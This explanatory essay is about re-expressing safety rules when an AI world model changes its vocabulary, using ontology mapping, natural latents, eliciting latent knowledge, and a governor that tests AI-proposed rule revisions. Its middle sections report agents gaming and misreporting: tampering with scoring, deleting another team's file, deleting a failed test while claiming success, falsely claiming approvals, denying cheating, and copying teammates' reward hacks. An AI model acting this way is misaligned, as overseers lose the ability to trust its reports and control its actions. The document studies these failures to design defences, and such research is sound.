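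The paper's printed formula has *φ*⁻¹*A*₀*φ* and *φA*₁*φ*⁻¹ in the observation terms, but these products are undefined because the matrices' dimensions don't match. The version above follows the paper's prose, which compares *A*₀*φ* with *A*₁ and *A*₁*φ*⁻¹ with *A*₀.

### A corridor with an extra cell

In de Blanc's example, an agent is in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells.

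A program started from random maps and made small changes that improved the fit. It got stuck at several different solutions, and this was the best of ten runs:

| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 | Value under the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

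The new end cells match the old end cells, and the new middle cell is about equally likely to match either old inner cell. Only old cell 4 had value, so only new cell 5 has value. The agent should go to the right end, as most people would expect.

The fit is imperfect because a four-cell corridor can't fully reproduce a five-cell one. In the new model, an agent that steps right from the middle cell always arrives in cell 4. The detour through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of 0.36 and cell 5 about 0.50. This one column adds −log₂ 0.36, or about 1.5 bits, to the total that the program minimises.

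De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends, but the middle cell returns to itself with probability 0.276 and lands on each neighbour with probability about 0.36. The error doesn't affect a goal about the right end. But suppose a safety rule forbade entering old cell 3 because there was a hole in the floor. The translated rule gives new cell 4 a full penalty and the middle cell about half of one. A cautious engineer would forbid both cells until someone had checked where the hole was.

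De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it is computationally intractable for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions never change, so it would not work at a site that replaces its motion detector with badge readers. The method does not use names either, and no fit to behaviour could distinguish two gases that had the same effect on every sensor and behaved alike in the air, even if one was far more poisonous. De Blanc expected programmers to write the goal for one model they understood and have a program translate it into many others before they switched the agent on, which would at least give them time to inspect the results.

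### Variables that every accurate model determines

De Blanc's program searches for a map between two particular models. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which variables are safe to use when nobody has seen the new model yet. Their answer concerns a hidden variable Λ in the old model and two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Two properties matter:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
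- **Redundancy:** *X*₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is *X*₂ alone.

A variable with both properties is called a "natural latent". One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the gas. Either portion is enough to estimate the temperature precisely. Once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion give almost no information about those in the other.

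Suppose the old and new models give the same probabilities for *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each model's hidden variables fully explain how *X*₁ and *X*₂ are related. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Λ is then guaranteed to be a function of the new model's hidden variables, whatever those are, if and only if Λ is a natural latent.

If *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine Λ, then Λ is part of the information they share. All of that information has to pass through the new model's hidden variables, so those variables must determine Λ too. Conversely, suppose the hidden variables determine Λ whichever new model is used. The new model could use *X*₁ itself as its hidden variable, because once *X*₁ is known, *X*₂ adds no information about it. So *X*₁ must determine Λ. The new model could equally use *X*₂, so *X*₂ must determine Λ as well.

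Suppose two wall sensors in the storage room both respond to the total amount of gas, and the air is well mixed. Each reading gives the total almost exactly, and once you know the total, the sensors' small errors are independent. Any later model that explains both readings must therefore contain enough information to compute the total, as a model with `gas_A` and `gas_B` does. The same argument does not apply to `occupied`, because neither a motion log nor a badge log alone determines whether somebody is in the room.

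The theorem guarantees that a function exists but doesn't supply it. Wentworth and Lorell say that people or machines would still have to work out which words refer to which variables.

### Small errors and rare cases

Real variables seldom meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, with uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. In their example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same again. Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias mediates between them. The majority result is almost redundant because both batches usually have the same one. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By the theorem, someone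 who knows the bias has at most twice as much uncertainty about that majority, or about 0.12 bits.

Nearly all of the average uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half, for which heads and tails are almost equally likely to be the majority. Similarly, whether a limit such as `gas ≤ 50` is met would be easy to recover at 10 ppm or 200 ppm but uncertain near 50 ppm. Averages can also mask rare failures. If a translation were perfect except for one hour in 10,000, when it was no better than a coin toss, its average uncertainty would be only 0.0001 bits, so an engineer would also want to know whether that hour coincided with a gas leak.

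The assumption most likely to fail is that the two models agree about the observations, because scientists often replace a model when its predictions were wrong. When chemists found that the storage room's fan removes gas B more slowly than gas A, they changed what the model predicts about the next minute's readings. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if *X*₁ is the current reading and *X*₂ is the reading a minute later. It may still apply to readings from two sensors at the same moment, since Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the chosen pair. Their error terms allow the mediation and redundancy conditions to hold approximately, but the models must agree exactly about that pair.

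They claim no more than this for scientific theories. A natural latent carries over to the extent that the old theory's predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ were right and the new theory fully accounts for the link between *X*₁ and *X*₂. Newton's predictions, for example, are accurate at everyday speeds. Outside the range where the two theories agree, several extensions of a concept may fit equally well, which Armstrong calls splintering. Many safety rules apply outside that range because they deal with accidents, which an old model is most likely to have been wrong about.

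### The direct translator and the human simulator

One could train a program to find a map instead of proving that one exists. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this with an imaginary vault that contains a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's locks and machines. Part of the system, the predictor, uses a plan and the video so far to predict what the camera will show next. People approve plans whose predicted videos look good. However, a plan could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

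Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second program, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They describe two reporters that training might produce.

The direct translator is an interpretation map that computes the variables people use from the variables the predictor uses. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the plan and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

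People can label only the cases in which they know what happened. Both reporters answer all of those correctly, so training does not favor either one. If somebody labels a case wrongly, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better. The reporters disagree when tampering would fool people, and nobody can provide reliable labels for such cases.

Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to get better labels, and find a way for each to fail:

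| Source of labels | How a bad reporter could still pass |
|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels the result | It reasons like an observer who checks for every trick that people know |
| AI assistants help people to learn more about the world first | The predictor may have learned facts that would take people far more computation to discover |
| People adopt whichever model predicts best | The best model may have no variable for "diamond", so people can't use it to label anything except the video |

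In the last row, the training method needs the very translation that it was meant to produce.

Training could also favour reporters with some property that the direct translator has and the human simulator lacks. For example, the direct translator's answers depend on details of the predictor's state that a human observer would miss, so a trainer might reward answers that vary with that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary as required without being any more truthful.

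These are worst-case arguments, in which Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible way for it to fail. They think it quite possible that ordinary training would produce the direct translator, but a perfect score on the labelled cases would not show that training had done so. They also limit the problem to plain questions with clear answers, so a reporter that solved it might still not give useful answers about carbon-14.

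For the storage room, an engineer might train a reporter to answer "Is anybody inside?" from a learned model of the site. If guards label the examples by looking at the badge log, a reporter that predicts the guards' opinion will match every label but miss the visitor without a badge. Labels from a thorough search of the room would distinguish this reporter from one that answers truthfully. The engineer can get these labels because the room is small enough for people to search. The vault example was designed so that no such check is available.

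### Can a program extend a concept safely by itself?

The work on the vault led to a dispute about whether any program could be guaranteed to find the right reporter. One side began by assuming that the program receives correct labels for an easy set of cases. It required only that the program's reporter never say "yes" wrongly and that it say "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Since every "yes" is reliable, we can add the new case to the easy set and run the program again with more examples. If this process could always continue, the reporter would eventually answer every question correctly, including questions about situations nobody had imagined when labelling the first examples.

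The people who made this argument thought its conclusion was too good to be true, because how a concept extends to a strange situation depends on what the concept is for. They imagined a robot surgeon that rearranges a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog starves because no food on Earth can sustain it. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. Working out why the change matters for the dog but not for the diamond requires information about what people want from each, and the labels contained only plain facts. They suspected that no program could meet both requirements, but acknowledged that they had no proof.

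Critics objected that repetition adds no information. Anything the final reporter can establish must already follow from the first labels and the program's built-in assumptions. If two interpretations fit all the labels but disagree about a new case, a reporter that must never wrongly answer "yes" cannot answer "yes" there. In the storage room, for example, logs of the usual gas mix fit both the limit on the total and the limit on harm, so a reporter trained on them could safely approve only air that satisfies both.

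The reply was that this reasoning would rule out ordinary learning, since people and programs learn what counts as a cat even though no set of photographs logically settles it. That is a fair defence of learning, but it does not support a guarantee, which matters when the process is repeated. If each round has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that 1,000 rounds are all right is about 37%.

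One suggestion in the debate that fits safety rules well is for a reporter to answer "ambiguous" when unsure, and for a planner to choose only plans that get a clear "yes". The controller would then act on an under-approximation of the concept, and nobody would have to decide about the mirror-image dog unless a plan required one.

### Agents that invent their own predicates

In 2026, several groups reported agents that create, split or merge predicates as they learn. Most of these agents test a revision against their own past experience.

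*Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes its world model as logical rules. If something changes that the rules did not predict, the agent adds rules and, where necessary, new predicates. If a predicted change fails to happen, it removes the rules that predicted it. Before it stores a new predicate, it checks whether it already has one with an equivalent definition.

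In a game about crossing a field of lava, the agent invented a predicate that people can read as "moving". It used this predicate in its rule for changing position and in a second predicate, "moving into lava", which appears in its rule for dying. It reached the goal on its second attempt, while a standard learning method needed 129. But it learned about lava by dying on the first attempt, so a safety rule written in its own vocabulary would have come too late to prevent that death. Once such a rule existed, a later repair to "moving" could change what "moving into lava" covered without anyone editing the rule. A fingerprint of the definitions, like the one ProofPatch keeps, would reveal the change.

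This agent repairs its model only after a wrong prediction. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent that also looks for missing distinctions. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games in which a player sees only pixels and has to discover the objects, the rules and the goal. The agent groups its experience by type of object, action and context. The games are deterministic, so if the same action on the same type of object has had different results, the agent's description must be leaving something out. For example, if clicking some tiles also flips the tile above, the agent would look for a feature that separates those tiles from the rest, and split the group.

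After each revision, the agent replays its whole history, and the new program has to reproduce every recorded change and reward. With this system, Claude Opus 4.8's score on the 25 public games rose from 1.5% to 78.4%. The score compares the number of actions taken with the number people need.

An experiment by Courtis and colleagues shows that replay can succeed even when a model covers only a small part of the world. They removed the part of the agent that tracks uncertain effects and guides exploration, and the score fell to 58.2%. In nine games where this change affected progress, the weaker agent discovered 449 effects and the full agent 920, yet the weaker agent's programs correctly modelled 96.4% of the effects it had seen. They acknowledge that replay guarantees nothing about objects the agent has never visited. Replay also makes its comparison in the revised vocabulary, so it can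 show that the new variables predict one another without establishing that an old predicate has kept its meaning.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoleWorld*, check merges more directly. Their system describes objects by the roles they play, such as a source of some material, because names can mislead. In some test worlds, cows attack and stones yield diamonds. A language model splits a role when one of its functions needs a separate description, and merges roles that work the same way. After a merge, it checks that the model still predicts the same outcomes for all recorded inputs. Xiao and colleagues state that passing this check is not independent evidence about unrecorded inputs, and that a finite record may be compatible with several ways of dividing the world into roles.

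Xiao and colleagues also tested how well the agent recovers from bad information by replacing 90% of the values in its description of the objects with wrong ones. After 300 test interactions, about 65.5% of the values were right, and the average error in predicted outcomes had fallen from about 51% to 15%. They take this as a sign that a model can become useful before it is fully correct. Such a model can help the agent do its task, but it is less reliable for applying a safety rule that mentions one of the values that are still wrong.

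An agent may also discard a predicate that a safety rule needs. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) score each candidate predicate by how many more goals the agent can achieve with it, minus a penalty for keeping it. In one set of tasks, the resulting library took up 8.0 kilobytes, compared with 18.3 for a system that kept everything. They prove that, under an idealised version of the score, the best model contains nothing irrelevant to the agent's goals. If all the goals in the storage room were about moving cylinders quickly, `occupied` would probably be one of the first variables the agent discarded.

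Their agent guards against losing old abilities with "regression probes", which test whether it can still achieve goals that the previous model supported. An engineer could add probes for the safety specification, such as one that checks whether the agent can still tell an empty room from one with a person lying on the floor. Such probes protect only the distinctions that somebody thought to include. In one of the tests by Dai and colleagues, the agent had to put one object next to a second and a third next to a fourth, and it succeeded less than 15% of the time. All of its practice goals had involved a single object or the agent's own state, so a predicate for "next to" could never qualify for inclusion in the world model, even when the language model proposed one.

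## Whether an AI system can be trusted to write the translation

Agents that invent and split their own predicates may change a model's vocabulary faster than people can rewrite the rules that depend on it, so people may want an AI system to rewrite the rules as well. The system might make an honest mistake, produce a translation that happens to make its own task easier without having planned to, or distort the rule deliberately. In the storage room, any of these could turn `gas ≤ 50` into `gas_A ≤ 50`, and nobody could tell from the formula which had happened. A second translation by an unrelated system will expose many honest mistakes, but guarding against the other two problems also requires controlling who approves the result.

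### Honest errors

When the change record contains a formula such as `gas = gas_A + gas_B`, ordinary software can make the substitution. An AI system is more useful when someone has to interpret a plain-language description, so tests on informal requirements are the most relevant.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) asked six language models to translate 15 requirements from software documents into linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers checked all 450 formulas by hand. GPT-5.2 was right 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 81%, Claude Opus 4.5 75% and GPT-5 mini, the weakest, 63%. These models are about a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

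Two short requirements accounted for many of the errors. One allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, and only about 5 of 30 attempts were right. A typical wrong formula permitted the override when neither condition held, but didn't forbid it when either did. The other allowed the person who started a call to talk and everyone else only to listen. About 8 of 30 attempts were right, and many of the others covered the speaker or the listeners but not both.

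The most common fault across all the wrong formulas was leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases). In 29 cases the model formulated an atomic proposition badly, and in 23 the formula could be true when the requirement was violated. Some models combined several conditions in one proposition. Others created separate propositions for "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful", which a checker would allow to be true at the same time. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model its propositions in advance. After a change of vocabulary, an engineer can do this by listing the new variables and their designations, though the model could still pick the wrong variable from the list.

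### How to score a translation

Some tests measure how much a formula looks like the reference answer. In *Optimizing Retrieval Augmented Generation for Object Constraint Language*, the small model Llama-3-8B scored 0.934 out of 1 for similarity without being given the metamodel that its constraints refer to. The best retrieval method raised this only to 0.936. Since the score barely changes when the model is given the vocabulary, a high score is weak evidence that a formula has the right meaning. `gas_A <= 50` would probably score well against a reference answer of `gas_A + gas_B <= 50`.

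In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) tried to score translations by their meaning. Their formulas state what a group of agents can bring about regardless of what the others do. On 218 test sentences, GPT-5.4 scored 85.6% when its prompt included a few examples. Qwen-Coder-7B, a much smaller model, scored 84.4% after training on similar sentences, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without examples, GPT-5.4 scored 69.4%, and about 69% of its correct answers differed in form from the reference.

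A program can normally test whether two formulas are equivalent, but Aruta and colleagues explain that the question is ill-posed here because each translator chooses its own names for the atomic propositions and there is no shared model in which to evaluate the formulas. They therefore asked six language models to judge equivalence and compared the verdicts with those of two human experts, who agreed with each other on 99.5% of 599 cases. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the experts 81.8% of the time on a sample that deliberately included many disputed cases. GPT-5.4, the best translator, was one of the worst judges. It scored 0.24, compared with 0.59 for Llama, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

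GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 erred mostly by rejecting harmless new names, such as `patient_discharged` for `discharged`. When both rejected an answer that Llama accepted, the experts agreed with Llama 160 times and disagreed 26 times. But a strict judge may be preferable for a safety rule after a redefinition, because a judge that readily accepts new names might mistake `badge_present` for another name for `occupied`. If the engineer decides on the new vocabulary first, a program can test equivalence, and people can concentrate on what each name means.

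When ontology matching is used to translate a safety rule, choosing a term that is too broad is a different error from choosing one that is too narrow, so a single accuracy figure would not be enough. For example, if a translated alert for an injured renal artery omits the medical codes for lacerations, it misses patients, whereas an extra code takes up some of a doctor's time. *AgentMap* (2026) searches for equivalent terms and for cases of subsumption, in which one term covers everything under another. *OntologyAligner* (2026) has a language model rank candidate biomedical terms with guidance from the ontology's hierarchy. Farinha's audit gives reason for caution about matching by text similarity, but it did not test a current language model.

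### Convenient translations and deliberate distortion

An AI system may also do what its task literally says in a way that defeats the task's purpose. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents do this on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios and 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each scenario ran five times and that cheating included tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

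The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a separate test on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. The table combines results from the two tests. Some of the Gray Swan scores come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the AISI scores come from *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026).

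| Model | Test | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ordinary tasks | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Ordinary tasks | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Ordinary tasks | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Ordinary tasks | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Ordinary tasks | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | Ordinary tasks | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary tasks | 62.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cybersecurity | 7.8% |
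| Claude Opus 4.7 | Cybersecurity | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cybersecurity | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Cybersecurity | 14.1% |

No agent had to rewrite a safety rule in either test, so these rates don't apply directly to that task. They do show that the choice of model matters a great deal.

A case from ordinary programming is closer to translation. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. One agent had to convert old tests after the program changed. It deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Zhang found severe cases of agents overstating success in about 2% of sessions and evading monitoring in a similar share. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

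It is hard to tell when such behaviour is deliberate. AISI cautions that cheating need not reflect a human-like intention to deceive, as 茄子's report notes. However, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. The list doesn't show how often this happens, but it is enough reason to guard against deliberate distortion.

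Asking the system whether it cheated is not a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models in AISI's test would not admit to cheating when asked. Reading the models' written reasoning did not expose every case either. Instructions not to cheat help only partly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test equipment.

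### A governor for AI-proposed rules

One way to use an untrusted system is to let it propose a revision and have a separate program decide whether to adopt it. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) develops this approach for rules that require a response within a certain time of a trigger, and calls the deciding program a symbolic governor. One such rule might require a storage room's fans to reach full speed within three minutes of a gas alarm in at least 90% of cases.

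Before deployment, a designer divides the trigger and the response into protected and adaptable parts:

trigger = protected trigger **or** adaptable trigger

response = protected response **and** adaptable response

In the storage room, the protected trigger could be an alarm while the room is occupied, and the adaptable trigger an alarm while it is empty. The protected response could be running the fans at full speed, and the adaptable response turning on a warning light. A revision may replace one adaptable part, change the time window or success threshold within limits set by the designer, or do both, but it may not change the protected parts. Because "or" joins the triggers and "and" joins the responses, every protected trigger still requires a response, and no response counts without the protected part, however many revisions are made and however bad the AI system's proposals are.

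### Why the evidence has to be fresh

The AI system proposes revisions after looking at past data. If it tries many candidates, one may fit that data by luck. The governor therefore selects a single candidate, leaves the old rule in force, and tests the candidate only on triggers that occur afterwards. After *q* completed cases with an observed success rate *p̂*, it calculates a cautious lower estimate of the success rate:

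*p̂* − √(log(1/*δ*_q) / 2*q*), where *δ*_q = 6*δ* / (π²*q*²)

Here *δ* is the test's acceptable probability of error. The values *δ*_1, *δ*_2 and so on add up to *δ*, so the governor can repeat the calculation after every case without exceeding that probability. It adopts the candidate when the estimate reaches the required threshold. Later revisions get smaller and smaller shares of a total acceptable probability of error, which limits the chance of a wrong certification over the system's lifetime.

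Lanotte tested this with simulated candidates whose true success rate was 89.9%, just below a threshold of 90%. Adopting the AI system's choice directly meant accepting the candidate in all 1,000 runs. An ordinary statistical test, repeated after each new case, accepted it in 190 runs, and the governor's test accepted it in none. The governor accepted every candidate with a true rate of 98%, but needed a median of 1,461 cases to do so.

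### Failures that an average hides

A high overall success rate can conceal failures on the triggers that matter most. If a share *w* of triggers is protected, then

overall rate = *w* × protected rate + (1 − *w*) × rate for the others

With 1% of triggers protected, a rule that fails on every protected trigger and succeeds on all the others has an overall rate of 99%. Lanotte therefore adds a second test, which uses the same kind of lower estimate but counts only protected triggers. The candidate has to pass both. In the following simulations, every protected response failed and every other response succeeded, with 200 runs for each row and a threshold of 90%:

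| Protected share | Overall success rate | Adopted using the overall test only | Adopted using both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 200 | 0 |
| 3% | 97% | 200 | 0 |
| 5% | 95% | 200 | 0 |
| 7% | 93% | 167 | 0 |

The system that proposed these revisions was a simple statistical model trained to predict the overall success rate. It was not given the rate for protected triggers. Its proposals clearly illustrate the second worry, that a translation can favour the quantity its translator optimises even when the translator has no intent to harm anyone.

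A more realistic simulation used 30,000 hospital alarms for low blood oxygen. The AI system proposed extending the response window from three time units to eight. The new rule succeeded in 95.3% of cases overall but only 60.8% of the protected ones, which represented the most critical patients. It would have passed the overall test alone after 3,321 cases, but it never passed the two tests together. Lanotte chose the probabilities rather than deriving them from patient data. Another simulation covered a series of revisions. With only the overall test, a rule was adopted while the protected success rate was below its threshold in 27 of 100 histories, compared with none when both tests were used.

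The second test is slow when protected triggers are rare. Even if every protected response succeeds, the governor needs 928 of them to confirm a 90% rate at the error level in Lanotte's example. If 1% of triggers are protected, it must wait for about 92,800 triggers. In one simulation, a candidate with a protected success rate of 92% was good enough but did not pass before the run ended. The governor also tries only one candidate for each version of the rule, so a candidate that never passes can block further revisions.

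### Which version applies to an unfinished case

A rule may change while the system still has time to respond to an earlier trigger. Suppose a rule gives fans three minutes to reach full speed after an alarm. An alarm sounds at 09:00, a revision at 09:02 extends the limit to eight minutes, and the fans reach full speed at 09:05. Under Lanotte's version rule, this is a failure because each case keeps the version under which it began. Otherwise, a revision could excuse a response that missed its original deadline, and two identical sequences of alarms and responses could get different results depending on when the revision took effect.

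The old monitor therefore has to keep running until its last case is complete. In Lanotte's hospital simulation, monitoring the old rule and the candidate together took about three times as long per event, but still less than a microsecond. Lanotte distinguishes the governor, which determines whether a new rule may take effect, from a 2023 method by Carwehl and colleagues, which preserves intermediate monitoring results when a requirement changes.

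Under the version rule, if an alarm began while `occupied` still meant motion, the site has to judge that case by motion, so it can't remove the motion detector as soon as the new rule starts.

### What the governor does not cover

Lanotte's guarantee covers the cases in the test and extends to later ones only if the system's behaviour stays stable. More importantly for re-expressing a specification, the set of atomic propositions is fixed throughout. A revision can combine them differently, but the method assumes that each one keeps its meaning.

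Suppose the site redefines `occupied` so that it depends on badges instead of motion. The protected trigger, "alarm while occupied", keeps the same text, so the governor does not reject the change. A visitor without a badge does not set off the trigger, so the test for protected triggers never counts that visit. The success rate could be 100% even if every such visitor were in danger. A person has to compare the old and new meanings of `occupied` before anyone can rely on the governor's evidence.

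The AI system has more freedom in Delgrange's proposal for "foundation world models", in which a language model rewrites both the specification and the world model. The language model may base new specifications on human instructions or on the agent's own first experiences. Delgrange also suggests using the verifier's successful checks as a reward to train the language model further.

If one system writes both the rule and the model, that reward could encourage it to make them agree by weakening the rule instead of improving the model, because the verifier would reward either change. Delgrange's outline has no protected part like Lanotte's. Adding one would be a sensible precaution, provided the language model could not redefine the terms in it.

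### A procedure with several translators

The precautions suggest a procedure for the storage room:

1. Several unrelated AI systems translate the old rule separately, using the same change record.
2. A solver searches for a case in which two translations give different results.
3. People who know the room rule on that case and discard every translation that disagrees with them. The solver then searches again among the rest.
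4. An AI system that has not seen the old rule describes the surviving formula in plain language, and a person compares the description with the rule's recorded purpose.
5. Someone other than the system that the rule governs decides whether to adopt it.

AI systems that translate the specification independently should not see one another's drafts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when they knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did it again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An engineer should therefore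 keep even rejected drafts from the other translators.

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, about a quarter of all formulas were wrong. The success rates for the individual requirements imply that two formulas for the same requirement would both be wrong about 13% of the time, compared with about 6% if errors were independent. The rate is higher because some requirements were hard for every model. Two wrong formulas may still differ, which would alert the engineer. But several models reversed the "if" and "then" in the manual-override requirement, so they could have produced the same wrong formula.

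**The solver.** Suppose three systems return these limits for an occupied room:

- `gas_A + gas_B ≤ 50`
- `gas_A ≤ 50 and gas_B ≤ 50`
- `gas_A + 5 × gas_B ≤ 70`

A solver can find that 40 ppm of each gas separates the second limit from the other two, and that 25 ppm of each separates the first from the third. It compares what the formulas mean, so differences in wording don't matter. This helps because the same model often writes the same rule in several ways. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate model, but only 37% of the pairs of formulas it wrote for the same requirement had the same structure.

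The comparison works only if all the translations use the same variables. Comparing them will be harder for rules about long sequences of events. The solver may also return a state that could never occur, so the engineer should restrict it to possible states, taking care not to exclude accidents.

The engineer asks a toxicologist whether to forbid each of the two mixtures above. If the toxicologist forbids both, only the third limit remains. In general, each ruling eliminates at least one translation, so choosing among five translations takes at most four rulings.

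The procedure also always leaves one translation, even if all of them were wrong. If the original limit had been meant for pure gas A, the acceptable harm score would be 50, but the procedure would still select the limit of 70. The engineer should therefore also ask for rulings on cases near the remaining limit, such as 45 ppm of A with 5 ppm of B, even though there are no other translations left to compare. If the toxicologist rejects that air, the translators need to start again.

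**Back-translation.** Newcomb and Ochoa asked each model to explain its own formula, and found the explanations particularly helpful for difficult formulas. But a model that misunderstands its formula may describe what it meant to write. Having another system explain the formula is safer, provided it sees only the formula and the designations of the new variables. For `badge_present → gas_A + gas_B ≤ 50`, it should write "whenever a badge is in the room", which might remind a reader that visitors may not have badges. If it had seen the old rule, it might write "whenever the room is occupied" and hide the problem.

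Translating the formula back into the old vocabulary is a weaker check. If one system swaps the north and south zones and another swaps them back, the result matches the original even though the translation is wrong. An engineer can measure how well readers detect errors by mixing deliberately wrong formulas into the set.

The system that runs the fans should not choose the winning translation or decide which cases the toxicologist sees, because a lenient rule is easier for it to satisfy. Copies of the system should not do so either, since they may share its errors and incentives. Approvals should be kept in a record that the system cannot edit, because agents in Zhang's study claimed approvals they had not received. The system also should not write the change record without review, because all the other translators use that record and the system could influence them through it.

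### Is checking easier than writing?

The argument for optimism is that people can check a translation without being able to write one. A solver can find a concrete case where two complicated formulas disagree, and a toxicologist can judge that case without knowing any logic. Extra attempts also help if there is a way to recognise a good one. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, GPT-5.2 was right 83% of the time on a single attempt, but for 93% of requirements it produced at least one correct formula in five attempts. If AI systems write the drafts, engineers can spend their time on the cases where formulas disagree.

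This works well for errors that produce a visible disagreement. It is less convincing as a check on the intended meaning, because none of the checkers has access to that meaning. The solver compares translations with one another, and a language model acting as judge compares them with a reference written by a person. GPT-5.4's results also showed that a model that writes translations well may not judge them well. Human rulings add new information, but only about the cases people see.

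The systems can also share a mistake that came from their instructions. Suppose the change record describes `badge_present` as "somebody is in the room", which overlooks visitors without badges. Five unrelated systems could then all replace `occupied` with `badge_present`, and the solver would find no difference between their rules. The back-translation would repeat the false description. Somebody would have to compare the badge log with the room itself to find the error, for example by double coding the two devices and checking camera footage.
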